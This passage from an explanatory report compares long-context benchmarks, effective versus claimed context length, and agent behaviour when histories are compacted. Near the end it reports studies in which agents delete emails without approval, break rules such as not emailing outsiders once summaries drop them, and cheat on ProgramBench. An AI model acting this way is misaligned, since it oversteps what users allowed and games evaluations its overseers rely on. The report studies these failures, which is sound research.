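The rule that picks the final answer out of the model's text also affects the score. Verma graded the same set of Qwen3-8B answers to the mathematics problems using three extraction rules, and accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%.

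RULER leaves the effect of prompt wording on effective length largely open. Even with the same wording, the inference engine (the program that runs the model) can change what the model receives. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared engines and found that some add a hidden start-of-text marker. Removing it raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by up to 8.3 percentage points. Another engine, Ollama, applies a repetition penalty by default, and turning it off raised one model's accuracy by 11.7 points. On a set of 198 harder science questions, such changes shifted accuracy by at most 3.5 points, or about seven questions.

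These measurements come from short inputs, so they don't show how much an engine would change a score at 128K. The repetition penalty could plausibly do more harm on tests such as RULER, where the model often has to copy strings from its input.

Hardware can limit the context lengths that a test covers. Verma's first attempt to run Qwen3-32B with a 32K limit failed for lack of memory, and the engine estimated that only about 12,200 tokens would fit. The model ran after Verma lowered the limit to 30K and let the engine use more of the memory. The tests therefore stopped at 28K, so the result of "at least 28K" partly reflects the machine's memory.

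Readers often can't check any of this. Verma cites a 2026 survey that found 9,018 papers whose researchers had run language models on their own machines. Of those that released no code, only about 36% named the engine they used.

### A reporting checklist

Besides the task, threshold, tokenizer and settings already described, a report of an effective length should give:

- the score at every tested length, with a 95% interval
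- the number of examples at each length, and how many separate questions and texts they came from
- the last length that passed and the first that clearly failed, or "at least" the longest tested length if none failed
- the scale used for any interpolated crossing
- the share of answers that hit the output limit, and the rule for extracting answers
- the full prompt, the engine and its version, and any default settings that alter the prompt or the output
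- any results left out, and why

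## How far do the models of 2025 and 2026 hold up?

The best models of spring 2026 kept most of their accuracy on retrieval tests up to several hundred thousand tokens, but on a test that required following a chain of changes, the accuracy of models released later that year fell to chance before their inputs reached 64K tokens. Over the same period, the largest widely used context windows stayed at about a million tokens.

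### Tests that reach a million tokens

Developers who report scores on very long inputs often use two tests that OpenAI released with GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and described in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*.

**MRCR** (multi-round coreference) is a harder version of the needle-in-a-haystack test. Google introduced the task in its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5, and OpenAI published its own version. The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking an assistant for short pieces of writing. The same request, such as "write a poem about tapirs", occurs two, four or eight times, and each time the assistant writes a different poem. The conversation also contains similar pieces, such as a story about tapirs or a poem about frogs. At the end, the model has to reproduce one particular reply, such as the third poem about tapirs, with a random code in front of it.

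A reply without the code scores zero. Otherwise, a program compares the reply with the correct text:

> similarity = 2 × matching characters / (characters in the reply + characters in the correct text)

If the correct poem has 400 characters and the model reproduces only the first 200, it scores 2 × 200 / (200 + 400) = 67%. An average of 74% therefore doesn't mean the model got 74% of the questions right.

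**GraphWalks** fills the input with a list of links between nodes named by random strings. In one version, the model has to name every node a certain number of steps from a given node. If A links to B and C, and B links to D, the answer for two steps from A is D. In the "parents" version, the model has to name every node that links to a given one. The F1 score falls when the model leaves out correct nodes or adds wrong ones. OpenAI points out that a reader could solve MRCR in a single pass through the text, while GraphWalks requires going back and forth.

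GPT-4.1 found a single needle at every position up to 1M tokens, but it scored much lower on MRCR and GraphWalks. On MRCR with only two identical requests, it scored 57.2% at 128K tokens and 46.3% at 1M. On the steps version of GraphWalks, it scored 61.7% on inputs below 128K and 19.0% on longer ones.

### Developers' own scores by length

By 2026 OpenAI was reporting scores on a second version of MRCR, usually with eight identical requests. OpenAI doesn't explain in its newer launch posts how this version differs from the first, so scores from the two are not directly comparable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives percentage scores for eight bands of input length.

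| Input length | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K–8K | – | 97.3 | 98.1 |
| 8K–16K | – | 91.4 | 93.0 |
| 16K–32K | – | 97.2 | 96.5 |
| 32K–64K | – | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| 64K–128K | – | 86.0 | 83.1 |
| 128K–256K | 59.2 | 79.3 | 87.5 |
| 256K–512K | – | 57.5 | 81.5 |
| 512K–1M | 32.2 | 36.6 | 74.0 |

Up to 128K, the two GPT models are almost equal. With each band weighted by the number of tokens it spans, GPT-5.4 averages 89.3 over this range and GPT-5.5 averages 87.7. Over the full range to 1M, GPT-5.5 averages 79.2 and GPT-5.4 averages 53.6, so all of the improvement is above 128K.

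An effective length can hide this improvement. With a fixed pass mark of 75%, GPT-5.5's effective length is 512K and GPT-5.4's is 256K. *NoLiMa* instead requires 85% of a model's short-input score, which is 83.4% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 falls 0.3 points short in the 64K–128K band and passes again in the next one. If a model must also pass every shorter band, GPT-5.5's effective length is 64K, half of GPT-5.4's 128K, even though GPT-5.5 is far better on long inputs. OpenAI gives no margin of error for these scores, and a dip this small could easily be due to chance.

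GraphWalks gives a different picture of the same models. The scores are again in percent.

| Version and input length | Claude | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, 256K | 76.9 (Opus 4.7) | 62.5 | 73.7 |
| Steps, 1M | 41.2 (Opus 4.6) | 9.4 | 45.4 |
| Parents, 256K | 93.6 (Opus 4.7) | 82.8 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1M | 72.0 (Opus 4.6) | 44.4 | 58.5 |

When the context grows from 256K to 1M tokens, GPT-5.5 keeps 85% of its MRCR score but only 62% of its score on the steps version of GraphWalks. Claude Opus 4.7 is slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 on both versions of GraphWalks at 256K, although it is 28 points behind on MRCR.

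Opus 4.7 also did much worse on MRCR than Opus 4.6, the model it replaced, and the drop was even larger at 1M tokens than at 256K. The score at 1M fell from 78.3% to 32.2%, according to the technology help site All Things How, which cites Anthropic's system card. The Opus 4.7 figure matches OpenAI's table. The Opus 4.6 figure is second-hand, and the trade magazine R&D World gives 76%, but the drop is more than 40 points either way. Opus 4.7 improved on several coding tests over the same upgrade, so a newer and generally stronger model can have a shorter effective context length.

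Developers differ in how many long-input results they publish. For its own recent models, OpenAI gives a full curve on MRCR but results at only two lengths on GraphWalks. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 has sections on both tests. In OpenAI's comparison, Opus 4.7 has two points on the MRCR curve and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has none, though Google may have published its own results. In 2025, Stanford researchers listed the long-input results that developers had released and found none for Amazon's Nova Premier, which has a 1M-token window. For the smaller Nova Pro and Nova Lite, Amazon had published results on a needle test and one set of questions about stories.

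Third-party tables often fill these gaps, but some are unreliable. CodingFleet, which sells access to models, lists MRCR scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro and credits them to OpenAI, whose table has no such scores. It also gives Opus 4.7 both 32% and 56% for eight needles at 1M tokens. The 56% comes from a different test, which a reader who sees only "eight needles" could easily miss.

All these scores date from April 2026 or earlier, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Given Opus 4.7's results, these newer models may not all score higher.

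### Real documents in English and Chinese

MRCR and GraphWalks use artificial text. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 1,500 questions about real documents, including news, novels, laws, code and medical texts. Half of the questions are in English and half in Chinese, with 250 at each of six lengths from 8K to 256K tokens. They cover 25 kinds of task, such as putting shuffled chapters back in order and finding contradictions between two contracts.

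Writing hard questions about a 256K-token document takes people a very long time, so five leading models drafted the questions and answers, and human annotators chose, corrected and checked them. In an audit of 300 samples, 97.3% of the answers were fully correct. The same five models later took five of the top six places. They were among the strongest models available anyway, and the annotators generally threw out questions that all five got right, so it is hard to tell whether helping to write the test gave them an advantage.

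Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score, 73.4%, followed by GPT-5 with 72.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 69.9%. Most models got worse as the documents grew, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.5% at 8K and 71.8% at 256K. With 250 questions at each length, that difference could be chance. Under the 85% rule, its effective length is at least 256K, which is the longest length tested and a quarter of its claimed length. Chen and colleagues conclude that length alone, up to 256K, is no longer a useful stress test for the best models. That may be true of these questions, but GPT-5.4, a later model, lost 18 points on MRCR between its shortest inputs and the 128K–256K band.

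GLM-4.6, with a claimed length of 198K tokens, shows the clearest gap between claimed and effective length. Chen and colleagues ran it twice without reasoning, cutting text from the middle of any input longer than 190K tokens in one run and 120K in the other. The scores are in percent.

| Longest input allowed | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190K | 53.7 | 50.8 | 51.9 | 45.6 | 37.7 | 2.6 |
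| 120K | 54.0 | 49.9 | 52.3 | 46.2 | 38.7 | 34.1 |

On the longest documents, GLM-4.6 scored 2.6% when it read 190K tokens and 34.1% when the input was cut to 120K. Chen and colleagues found that its output became unstable near 190K tokens, which is still inside its context window.

The table again shows how fragile a single effective length can be. Under the 85% rule, the 190K run fails at 64K by less than a tenth of a point, so its effective length is 32K. The 120K run passes at 64K. Neither limit affects 64K inputs, so the difference comes only from rerunning the model.

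Chen and colleagues' other example of a gap is less convincing. They list MiniMax-Text-01 with a claimed length of 4M and a score of 45.0%, which they describe as behind most models with 128K windows. But only nine of the 25 models with 128K windows in their results score higher. A low average is also weak evidence about the effect of length, because a model can be weak on these tasks at 8K too. On RULER, MiniMax-Text-01 still scored 91.0% at 1M.

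Chen and colleagues also argue that training a model for longer contexts improves its scores more than making it larger. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and a 256K window scored 45.7%, while a version with 8 billion parameters and a 128K window scored 44.3%. But the smaller model was also newer, and it could use up to 32K tokens for its reasoning and answer, while models with 128K windows could use only 8K. Chen and colleagues also cut the middle out of any input that didn't fit a model's window, so the 128K models saw only part of the longest documents. As in most tests, no model read an input longer than its claimed window.

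The gap between English and Chinese is large for weaker models and small for the strongest. These are average scores in percent, with reasoning.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5 | 73.2 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 56.5 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.6 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 44.5 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.4 | 14.7 |

Apart from Google's Gemini 2.5 models, models from American and French developers generally did better in English, while those from Z.ai and MiniMax did better in Chinese. Chen and colleagues put Moonshot's Kimi in the second group, but with reasoning it scored 57.0% in English and 54.1% in Chinese. The documents and questions differ between the languages, so differences in difficulty could explain part of any gap. The scores are also averages over all six lengths, so they show that Llama does worse on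 long documents in Chinese than in English, but not whether its effective length is shorter in Chinese.

### A leaderboard at one length

*HELM Long Context* (2025) is a leaderboard by Yifan Mai and Johan Attia from CRFM, Stanford's centre for research on general-purpose AI models. It tests 11 models under the same conditions, with claimed context lengths from 300K to 10M tokens. The five tasks are the two question-answering tasks from RULER, multiple-choice questions about a novel, a summary of a novel, and MRCR, with 100 questions each.

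Mai and Attia limited inputs to 128K words, counted by spaces, so that every input would fit every model's window. The longest inputs are probably between 160K and 210K tokens, which is within every window but far below most of the claimed lengths. Llama 4 Scout, with a claimed length of 10M tokens, came eighth on inputs that filled at most about 2% of its window.

GPT-4.1 came first in Stanford's test with an average of 0.588 out of 1. It scored 0.97 on the questions about novels but only 0.214 on MRCR, where the best model, Writer's Palmyra X5, scored 0.256. OpenAI reported 57.2% for GPT-4.1 on MRCR at 128K, but with only two identical requests. Stanford's example asks for the sixth riddle about cars, so it must have at least six, which probably explains much of the difference.

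The summary scores, all below 0.18, understate the quality of the summaries. They are measured with ROUGE-L, which is based on how closely a summary matches the words and word order of a reference summary, and a good summary can use quite different words. These scores make up a fifth of the average and lower every model's total.

The leaderboard doesn't measure how performance declines as inputs get longer, because each task has only one maximum length. Its ranking is also very close to that of Stanford's leaderboard for general ability (rank correlation 0.90), which fits Yang and colleagues' argument that plain averages on long inputs mostly measure general ability.

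### Keeping track of changes

The newest of these tests gives the worst results for current models. In November 2026 the research institute Ai2 released StateBench, which tests how well a model keeps track of values that change over a long text. Ai2's *StateBench* explains its four levels with everyday examples:

| Level | Example in code | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values ("r-trivial") | x = 4, never changed | A birth date |
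| Replaced values ("aperiodic") | x = 4, later x = 2 | A thermostat setting |
| Running totals ("soluble") | x = x + 5 | The score in a game |
| Swaps and copies ("general finite") | x = y | A ball under one of several cups that a magician keeps moving |

The model only has to find the right line for a fixed or replaced value, but for a running total or a swap it has to work through the changes in order, and one mistake can make the final answer wrong.

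The design separates reading from calculating unusually well. A program writes a sequence of 8 to 64,000 updates at the hardest level, then turns it into the three easier versions. If *a* is 4, *b* is 9 and the hardest version swaps them, the running-total version adds 5 to *a* and subtracts 5 from *b*, and the replaced-value version sets *a* to 9 and *b* to 4. All versions have the same number of variables, with updates in the same places, so a difference between levels can't come from the amount of text.

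*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports StateBench results for four commercial models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. All four did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder levels, their accuracy fell to chance at input lengths somewhere between 10K and 64K tokens. Under any reasonable pass mark, each model therefore has an effective length below 64K tokens when it must track running totals and swaps. Its effective length is much longer on almost the same text when it only has to find the latest value.

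More updates also mean more steps of calculation, so the result doesn't show that length itself causes the failure. Paulsen's long sums have the same problem. Even a good reader would fail to follow 10,000 swaps without writing anything down.

To see how often real work resembles StateBench, the researchers took short Python programs from an existing test and counted the steps at which changing a variable could affect the final output. Harder StateBench problems have more of these steps. The Python programs fell into two groups, one with few such steps and one with many, so at least some ordinary code resembles the harder levels.

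Layout also affects scores. The researchers gave open models the same problems in six formats, such as lines of code or changes to spreadsheet cells. The problems were much easier in RULER's style than in a spreadsheet style. On fixed values, some small models scored near the maximum in RULER's format and near chance in the spreadsheet format. The published curves for open models show the best of the six formats, so they are optimistic. Models' scores on RULER itself may also be higher than they would be on similar problems in a less familiar layout.

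Part of the weakness may come from the transformer design. The researchers trained tiny models on these problems alone, with 8 to 256 updates, and tested them with up to 64,000. On the easier levels, transformers with rotary position embedding stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. Models with a Gated DeltaNet, a design that carries a running memory forward through the text, stayed accurate up to 64,000 updates on every level except the hardest. But two open models with 7 billion parameters, one of them with Gated DeltaNet layers, scored at chance on the hardest level at every length, so the design alone doesn't solve the problem.

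### Effective and claimed length since 2024

Between 2024 and early 2025, claimed length grew faster than effective length, at least for OpenAI's models. Since then, claimed lengths have barely changed, and the effective length for retrieval has grown, with at least one large drop. Three pairs of models can be compared on the same test. The MRCR lengths use a pass mark of 75%, and the *NoLiMa* lengths use 85% of the base score.

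| Models | Test | Effective length | Claimed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | *NoLiMa* | 8K to 16K | 128K to 1M |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | MRCR, second version | 256K to 512K | 1M, unchanged |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | MRCR, second version | At least 1M to below 256K | 1M, unchanged |

The Claude row relies on second-hand scores for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's progress has clearly been uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% on eight-needle MRCR at 1M tokens, according to R&D World. Opus 4.6 roughly quadrupled that score, and Opus 4.7 then lost most of the gain.

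The results don't form a single trend from 2024 to the end of 2026, because no test here covers models from the whole period. GPT-4.1 scored 46.3% on MRCR at 1M tokens with two identical requests, and GPT-5.5 scored 74.0% with eight. More requests should make the test harder, so GPT-5.5 is very probably much better. But OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on a different version of MRCR and at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, while GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model.

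*LongBench Pro* comes closest to a common scale because it tests GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the same questions. GPT-5 scored 72.6% and GPT-4o 49.4%, but these averages over all lengths don't show how far either model's effective length extends. RULER's original lengths stop at 128K, and strong models now pass all of them, so it can't show where their effective length ends. StateBench has no results for commercial models from 2024, so we can't tell whether 64K is an improvement.

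None of these tests used inputs longer than 1M tokens, so they can't confirm or refute claimed windows of 4M or 10M. The comparison between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is the most reliable one here because OpenAI published both models' scores on the same version of MRCR, at the same lengths and with the same reasoning setting. Other developers could allow similar comparisons by rerunning at least one older model whenever a test changes.

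## Does effective length predict how an agent behaves over a long session?

Effective length only loosely predicts how an agent behaves over a long session. It describes a single request, in which a model reads a text and answers a question about it. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task over many requests, calling tools such as a file reader or a web browser. Agents start to fail with much less material than you would expect from the best retrieval scores, and their performance over a long session also depends on how the software around the model trims the history.

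### How a session fills the window

In the sample session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, 4,200 tokens of standing instructions load first, and the user never sees them. According to Anthropic's *using claude code session management and 1m context*, the window also holds every tool call with its output and every file the agent reads. An agent fixing a bug might open three files, run the tests, read a long error log, edit one file and run the tests again. By then most of the context is material the agent fetched, and some of it is out of date, such as the first version of the edited file.

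A long agent session differs from a test with one long document and a question at the end. The agent decides what to read, so it can fail by stopping too early. A mistake stays in the context, and later steps may build on it. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of a mistake, only 37% of sessions will have none, though an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and correct it. The user's instructions come at the start and apply to every step, whereas in most tests the question comes last, where the model can use it most easily.

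### LOCA-bench

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests agents in an environment that grows while the task stays the same. It adapts 15 tasks from an existing agent benchmark. In one, the agent collects details of final exams from a course website and emails, then enters them in a spreadsheet. A program fills simulated versions of these services with as many courses, announcements and irrelevant messages as the tester wants.

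Zeng and colleagues measure the size of these surroundings by counting the tokens in all the tool outputs an agent would need to read. They tested seven sizes from 8K to 256K, with 75 runs at each size (five random versions of each task). A script checks the final state of the files and services and gives no partial credit. The table shows success rates in percent for five of the seven models, along with their effective lengths under the 85% rule, using the 8K score as the base.

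| Model | Window | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 | 32K |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 | 16K |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1M | 64.0 | 57.3 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16K |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 80.0 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 | 16K |
| Kimi K2 | 260K | 74.7 | 56.0 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 8K |

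With only 75 runs, these effective lengths are rough estimates. One more success at 32K would have doubled GPT-5.2's effective length. But the decline is far too large to be due to chance.

The table lists the size of the material, which differs from the context length because agents read selectively and sometimes read the same material more than once. At 128K, Gemini 3 Flash used an average of 101K tokens per task, GPT-5.2 used 141K and Claude Opus 4.5 used 433K. When a session exceeded a model's window, the testers kept only the most recent tokens, so Claude had to fetch some material again. Truncation probably explains part of Claude's decline, but it can't explain Gemini's, because Gemini's average session filled only a tenth of its window.

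Zeng and colleagues describe several failures that were rare in small environments. One agent had to find certain products in a shop with more than 200. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped. Another ignored an instruction to keep a file's column names. A third correctly read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46. For most models, the amount they read stopped growing once the environment reached about 96K tokens.

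In a larger setting, the task instructions stay the same, but the agent has more exams to enter and more pages to go through, so the number of steps grows with length, as in Paulsen's long sums. One result suggests that the number of steps matters a lot. When models could write a short program to call the tools and process the results, success at 128K rose from 38.7% to 49.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 10.7% to 24.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The program can go through every page in a loop, which saves the model steps, but it also keeps the raw output out of the context, so either could explain the improvement.

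Ordinary long-input tests predict these scores inconsistently. In ATLAS, GPT-5.2 ranks above Gemini 3 Flash on inputs up to 128K tokens and below it on inputs up to 1M. In LOCA-bench, GPT-5.2 is ahead at every size. The ATLAS ranking for the shorter range therefore seems the better predictor here, though the two tests used different reasoning settings for GPT-5.2.

### When tools summarise the history

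Most agent software handles a full context window by compaction. It asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) lists compaction as the default in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A simpler method, masking, deletes old tool outputs by a fixed rule without summarising them.

Compaction usually starts at a set number of tokens. Anthropic's API compacts at 150,000 input tokens by default, and developers can choose any threshold of at least 50,000. The sample code in OpenAI's *Compaction* uses 200,000. Agent programs typically wait until the context reaches 90% to 95% of the window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026).

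The stated reasons for compaction are mostly practical. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* gives cost and staying within the window. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* recommends compaction when long inputs make each call slow or expensive, and warns that it can't fix a request that is already over the limit. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code also gives quality as a reason, though it describes the effect of a fuller context on performance as "slight". BestHub's *Mastering Claude Code*, a summary of that guide, says the decline starts at around 300K to 400K tokens.

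### Does quality drop at 100,000 tokens?

Many developers use a much lower figure. *Don't trust large context windows* (Garrit, 2026) repeats a rule from a video that a model is in a "smart zone" up to about 100K tokens and a "dumb zone" beyond that, whatever the size of its window. Garrit cites RULER and Chroma's tests in support, but neither found a common cut-off near 100K, and the effective lengths measured with RULER ranged from below 4K to above 128K.

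Newer measurements don't show a cut-off around 100K either. GPT-5.5's MRCR score rose again just above 128K. Four commercial models had already failed StateBench's running-total and swap tasks by 64K. In LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 had lost 31 points when the environment reached 64K tokens, another 20 by 96K, and 11 more by 128K.

Salle and colleagues varied the context length that triggers compaction from 160K to 380K tokens and ran agents on three kinds of long job: reproducing the results of machine-learning papers (PaperBench), rebuilding a program from its behaviour and documentation (ProgramBench), and training a small language model (PostTrainBench). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have million-token windows, each scored about the same across that range. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400K window, scored 0.38 out of 1 on PaperBench with the trigger at 160K and about 0.60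 with triggers of 260K or more.

The older model did better with a longer history, the opposite of what the rule predicts. But the lowest trigger was already above 100K, so the experiment can't show whether these agents would have done better if they had stayed below 100K. The PaperBench and ProgramBench results also come from only three papers and two programs, with two runs per setting. A 100K limit is a reasonable reminder to keep sessions short, but no measurement here supports that exact number.

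### Rules that disappear from the context

A user's instructions can lose their effect because the software removes them from the context or because the model stops following them while they are still there. In the opinion article *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules*, Anand (2026) describes an agent that stops following its rules on the ninth day of a job. Anand attributes this to both causes. The article has no measurements, but researchers have studied each cause separately.

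Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. The software compacted the history into a summary once it passed 100K tokens, and a scripted message then told the agent to carry on, without approving any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30. It did so in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction to wait, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped it.

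They then planted similar rules in long histories and tested whether various methods of shortening the histories kept the rules. On average, the methods kept 17% of them. Truncating the history to its five most recent turns lost almost all of them. Summaries by a language model did better when the history was short. On one set of agent sessions, they kept about 90% of the rules at 10K tokens and fewer as the history grew towards 100K. This supports Garrit's other complaint, that automatic summaries come too late, although the summaries stayed about the same length and so had to leave out more of the longer histories.

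*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) traced rule violations after compaction to the summary. Seven models each received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. They never broke the rule while it was in view, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of trials. Three other models judged by majority vote whether 81 of the summaries had kept the rule. No agent broke it after the 18 summaries judged to have kept it, while 40% did after the 63 judged to have dropped it. When Chen put the rule back into a summary that had omitted it, violations by the one model tested fell from 60% to zero.

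Violations rose most for rules specific to an organisation, from 0% to 50%. They rose by only 6 points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not destroying a live database. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, which the software kept intact. Chen's histories were short and the summaries deliberately brief, so the 30% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

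Results from real sessions are better. Salle and colleagues examined 44 recorded coding sessions between developers and Claude Code and found that summaries kept 81% of 269 user instructions. The summaries lost only 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Compaction could do more damage over a longer job. On ProgramBench, which has three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted an average of 0.9 rules and the tenth omitted 1.9. However, the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules don't explain their behavior.

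Wang and colleagues preserved more than 90% of the user's rules with a fairly simple fix, software that extracted the rules and attached them to each summary. The loss of rules in summaries is therefore weak evidence about a model's effective length, since the model can't follow a rule that it no longer receives.

### Rules that models ignore while they are still there

The evidence that models stop following rules still in the window is weaker. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models a simulated fault to investigate and eight formatting rules to follow. Three rules required something, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. The contexts were at most about 35K tokens, so nothing dropped out of the window.

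In the version of the test that added 20 long tool descriptions, Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. Three of the four models with results for each rule showed this pattern, while Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout. Gamage also calculated the turn at which compliance falls below 50%, which amounts to an effective length measured in turns. For Mistral, it was 10.6, with a 95% interval from 5.0 to 16.7.

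A ban on bullet points is not a safety rule, and a model that already breaks it a quarter of the time at turn 5 never followed it reliably. In the two models that Gamage also tested with filler about as long as the tool descriptions, the content of the descriptions explained most or all of the effect, so distracting material may matter more than length here.

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) found almost no decline over conversations of up to 12 turns. Seven models both answered the current request and kept to an earlier rule 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much weaker than the others, at 62.4% overall. In 88.6% of failures, the models could still state the rule. A retrieval test would have scored those cases as successes, so a long effective length for finding facts doesn't guarantee that a model will act on what it finds.

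### The argument that long contexts are unnecessary

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) argue in *You don't need long context*, based on experiments at NVIDIA, that a model's effective length at 500K tokens hardly matters if software can keep the context short without losing accuracy. An agent can store a long document or its own history as a file and search it for the parts it needs. To recall the 40th of 500 coin tosses, for example, it can't rely on a summary, but it can look up the result in a log.

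The study tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 13 benchmarks, six with many steps, such as fixing software faults, and seven with long inputs. In the baseline runs, the models kept the whole history or received the whole input. In the short-context runs, they summarised their work whenever the context reached a set size, and they read long inputs through keyword searches and short extracts. The table shows percentage scores for six of the 13 benchmarks, with the short-context runs limited to 16K tokens.

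| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, full | Opus 4.5, 16K | GPT-5.6 Sol, full | GPT-5.6 Sol, 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 70.0 | 68.8 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 47.2 | 48.3 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| FRAMES (research in Wikipedia) | 81.0 | 79.6 | 90.2 | 87.1 |
| LongBench-v2 (long documents) | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning across documents) | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
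| RULER at 256K and 500K | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |

Across all settings of the many-step benchmarks, summaries changed scores by between −3.7 and +5.6 points. Even an agent that summarised after every action solved 70.2% of SWE-bench Verified with Opus 4.5, about the same as with its full history. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 82.4%, two points less than with its full history.

The set-up explains part of the gains on long inputs. Opus 4.5 has a 200K-token window, so it couldn't have read RULER's inputs in full. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain is better evidence because its window is 1.05M tokens. But RULER's tasks suit search and counting commands. For example, a program can find the most common words in a file without the model reading it.

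The savings also depend on pricing. Belcak and colleagues measured the cost of generating a token on three open models and found it 3.6 to 7 times as high with a 256K window as with a 16K one. They estimated that if providers passed on such savings, the many-step benchmarks would cost 2.2 to 8.8 times less with Opus and GPT. At current list prices, summarising at 16K cut the cost of SWE-bench Verified from $420 to $313 with Opus but raised it from $168 to $203 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Selective reading cut the cost of RULER with GPT-5.6 Sol from $726 to $45, also at list prices.

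### Where the full context still wins

On FRAMES, where the agent combines facts from up to 15 Wikipedia articles, both models scored 1.3 to 3.7 points higher with the full history than with any summarising setting. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better with its full history than with summarising at limits of 32K and below on Terminal-Bench and the multilingual version of SWE-bench.

Smaller open models lost more when Belcak and colleagues ran five of them on SWE-bench Verified. At a 16K limit, all five scored lower than with their full history. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because its long-winded replies left little room for work between summaries. At 32K, two of the five matched or beat their full-history scores, and Qwen 3.6 27B came within half a point of its own.

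The sessions in the many-step tests were also rather short. With the full history, the median session on SWE-bench Verified was 32K tokens for Opus and 18K for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the medians on FRAMES were 14K and 10K, so most sessions never came near the lengths at which these models struggle. The runs by Salle and colleagues are a better test of long work, since the GPT models compacted their context 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest compaction trigger. GPT-5.4 did no worse with this frequent compaction.

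Both studies used tasks that are easy to resume. Belcak and colleagues give the agent its original task again after every summary, so it can't lose the rules stated there. Salle and colleagues point out that on their benchmarks the goal is fixed and the work is saved in files the agent can reread. They contrast these benchmarks with OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. An agent that used GPT-5 with summaries scored 70.5 on a web-research test and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs.
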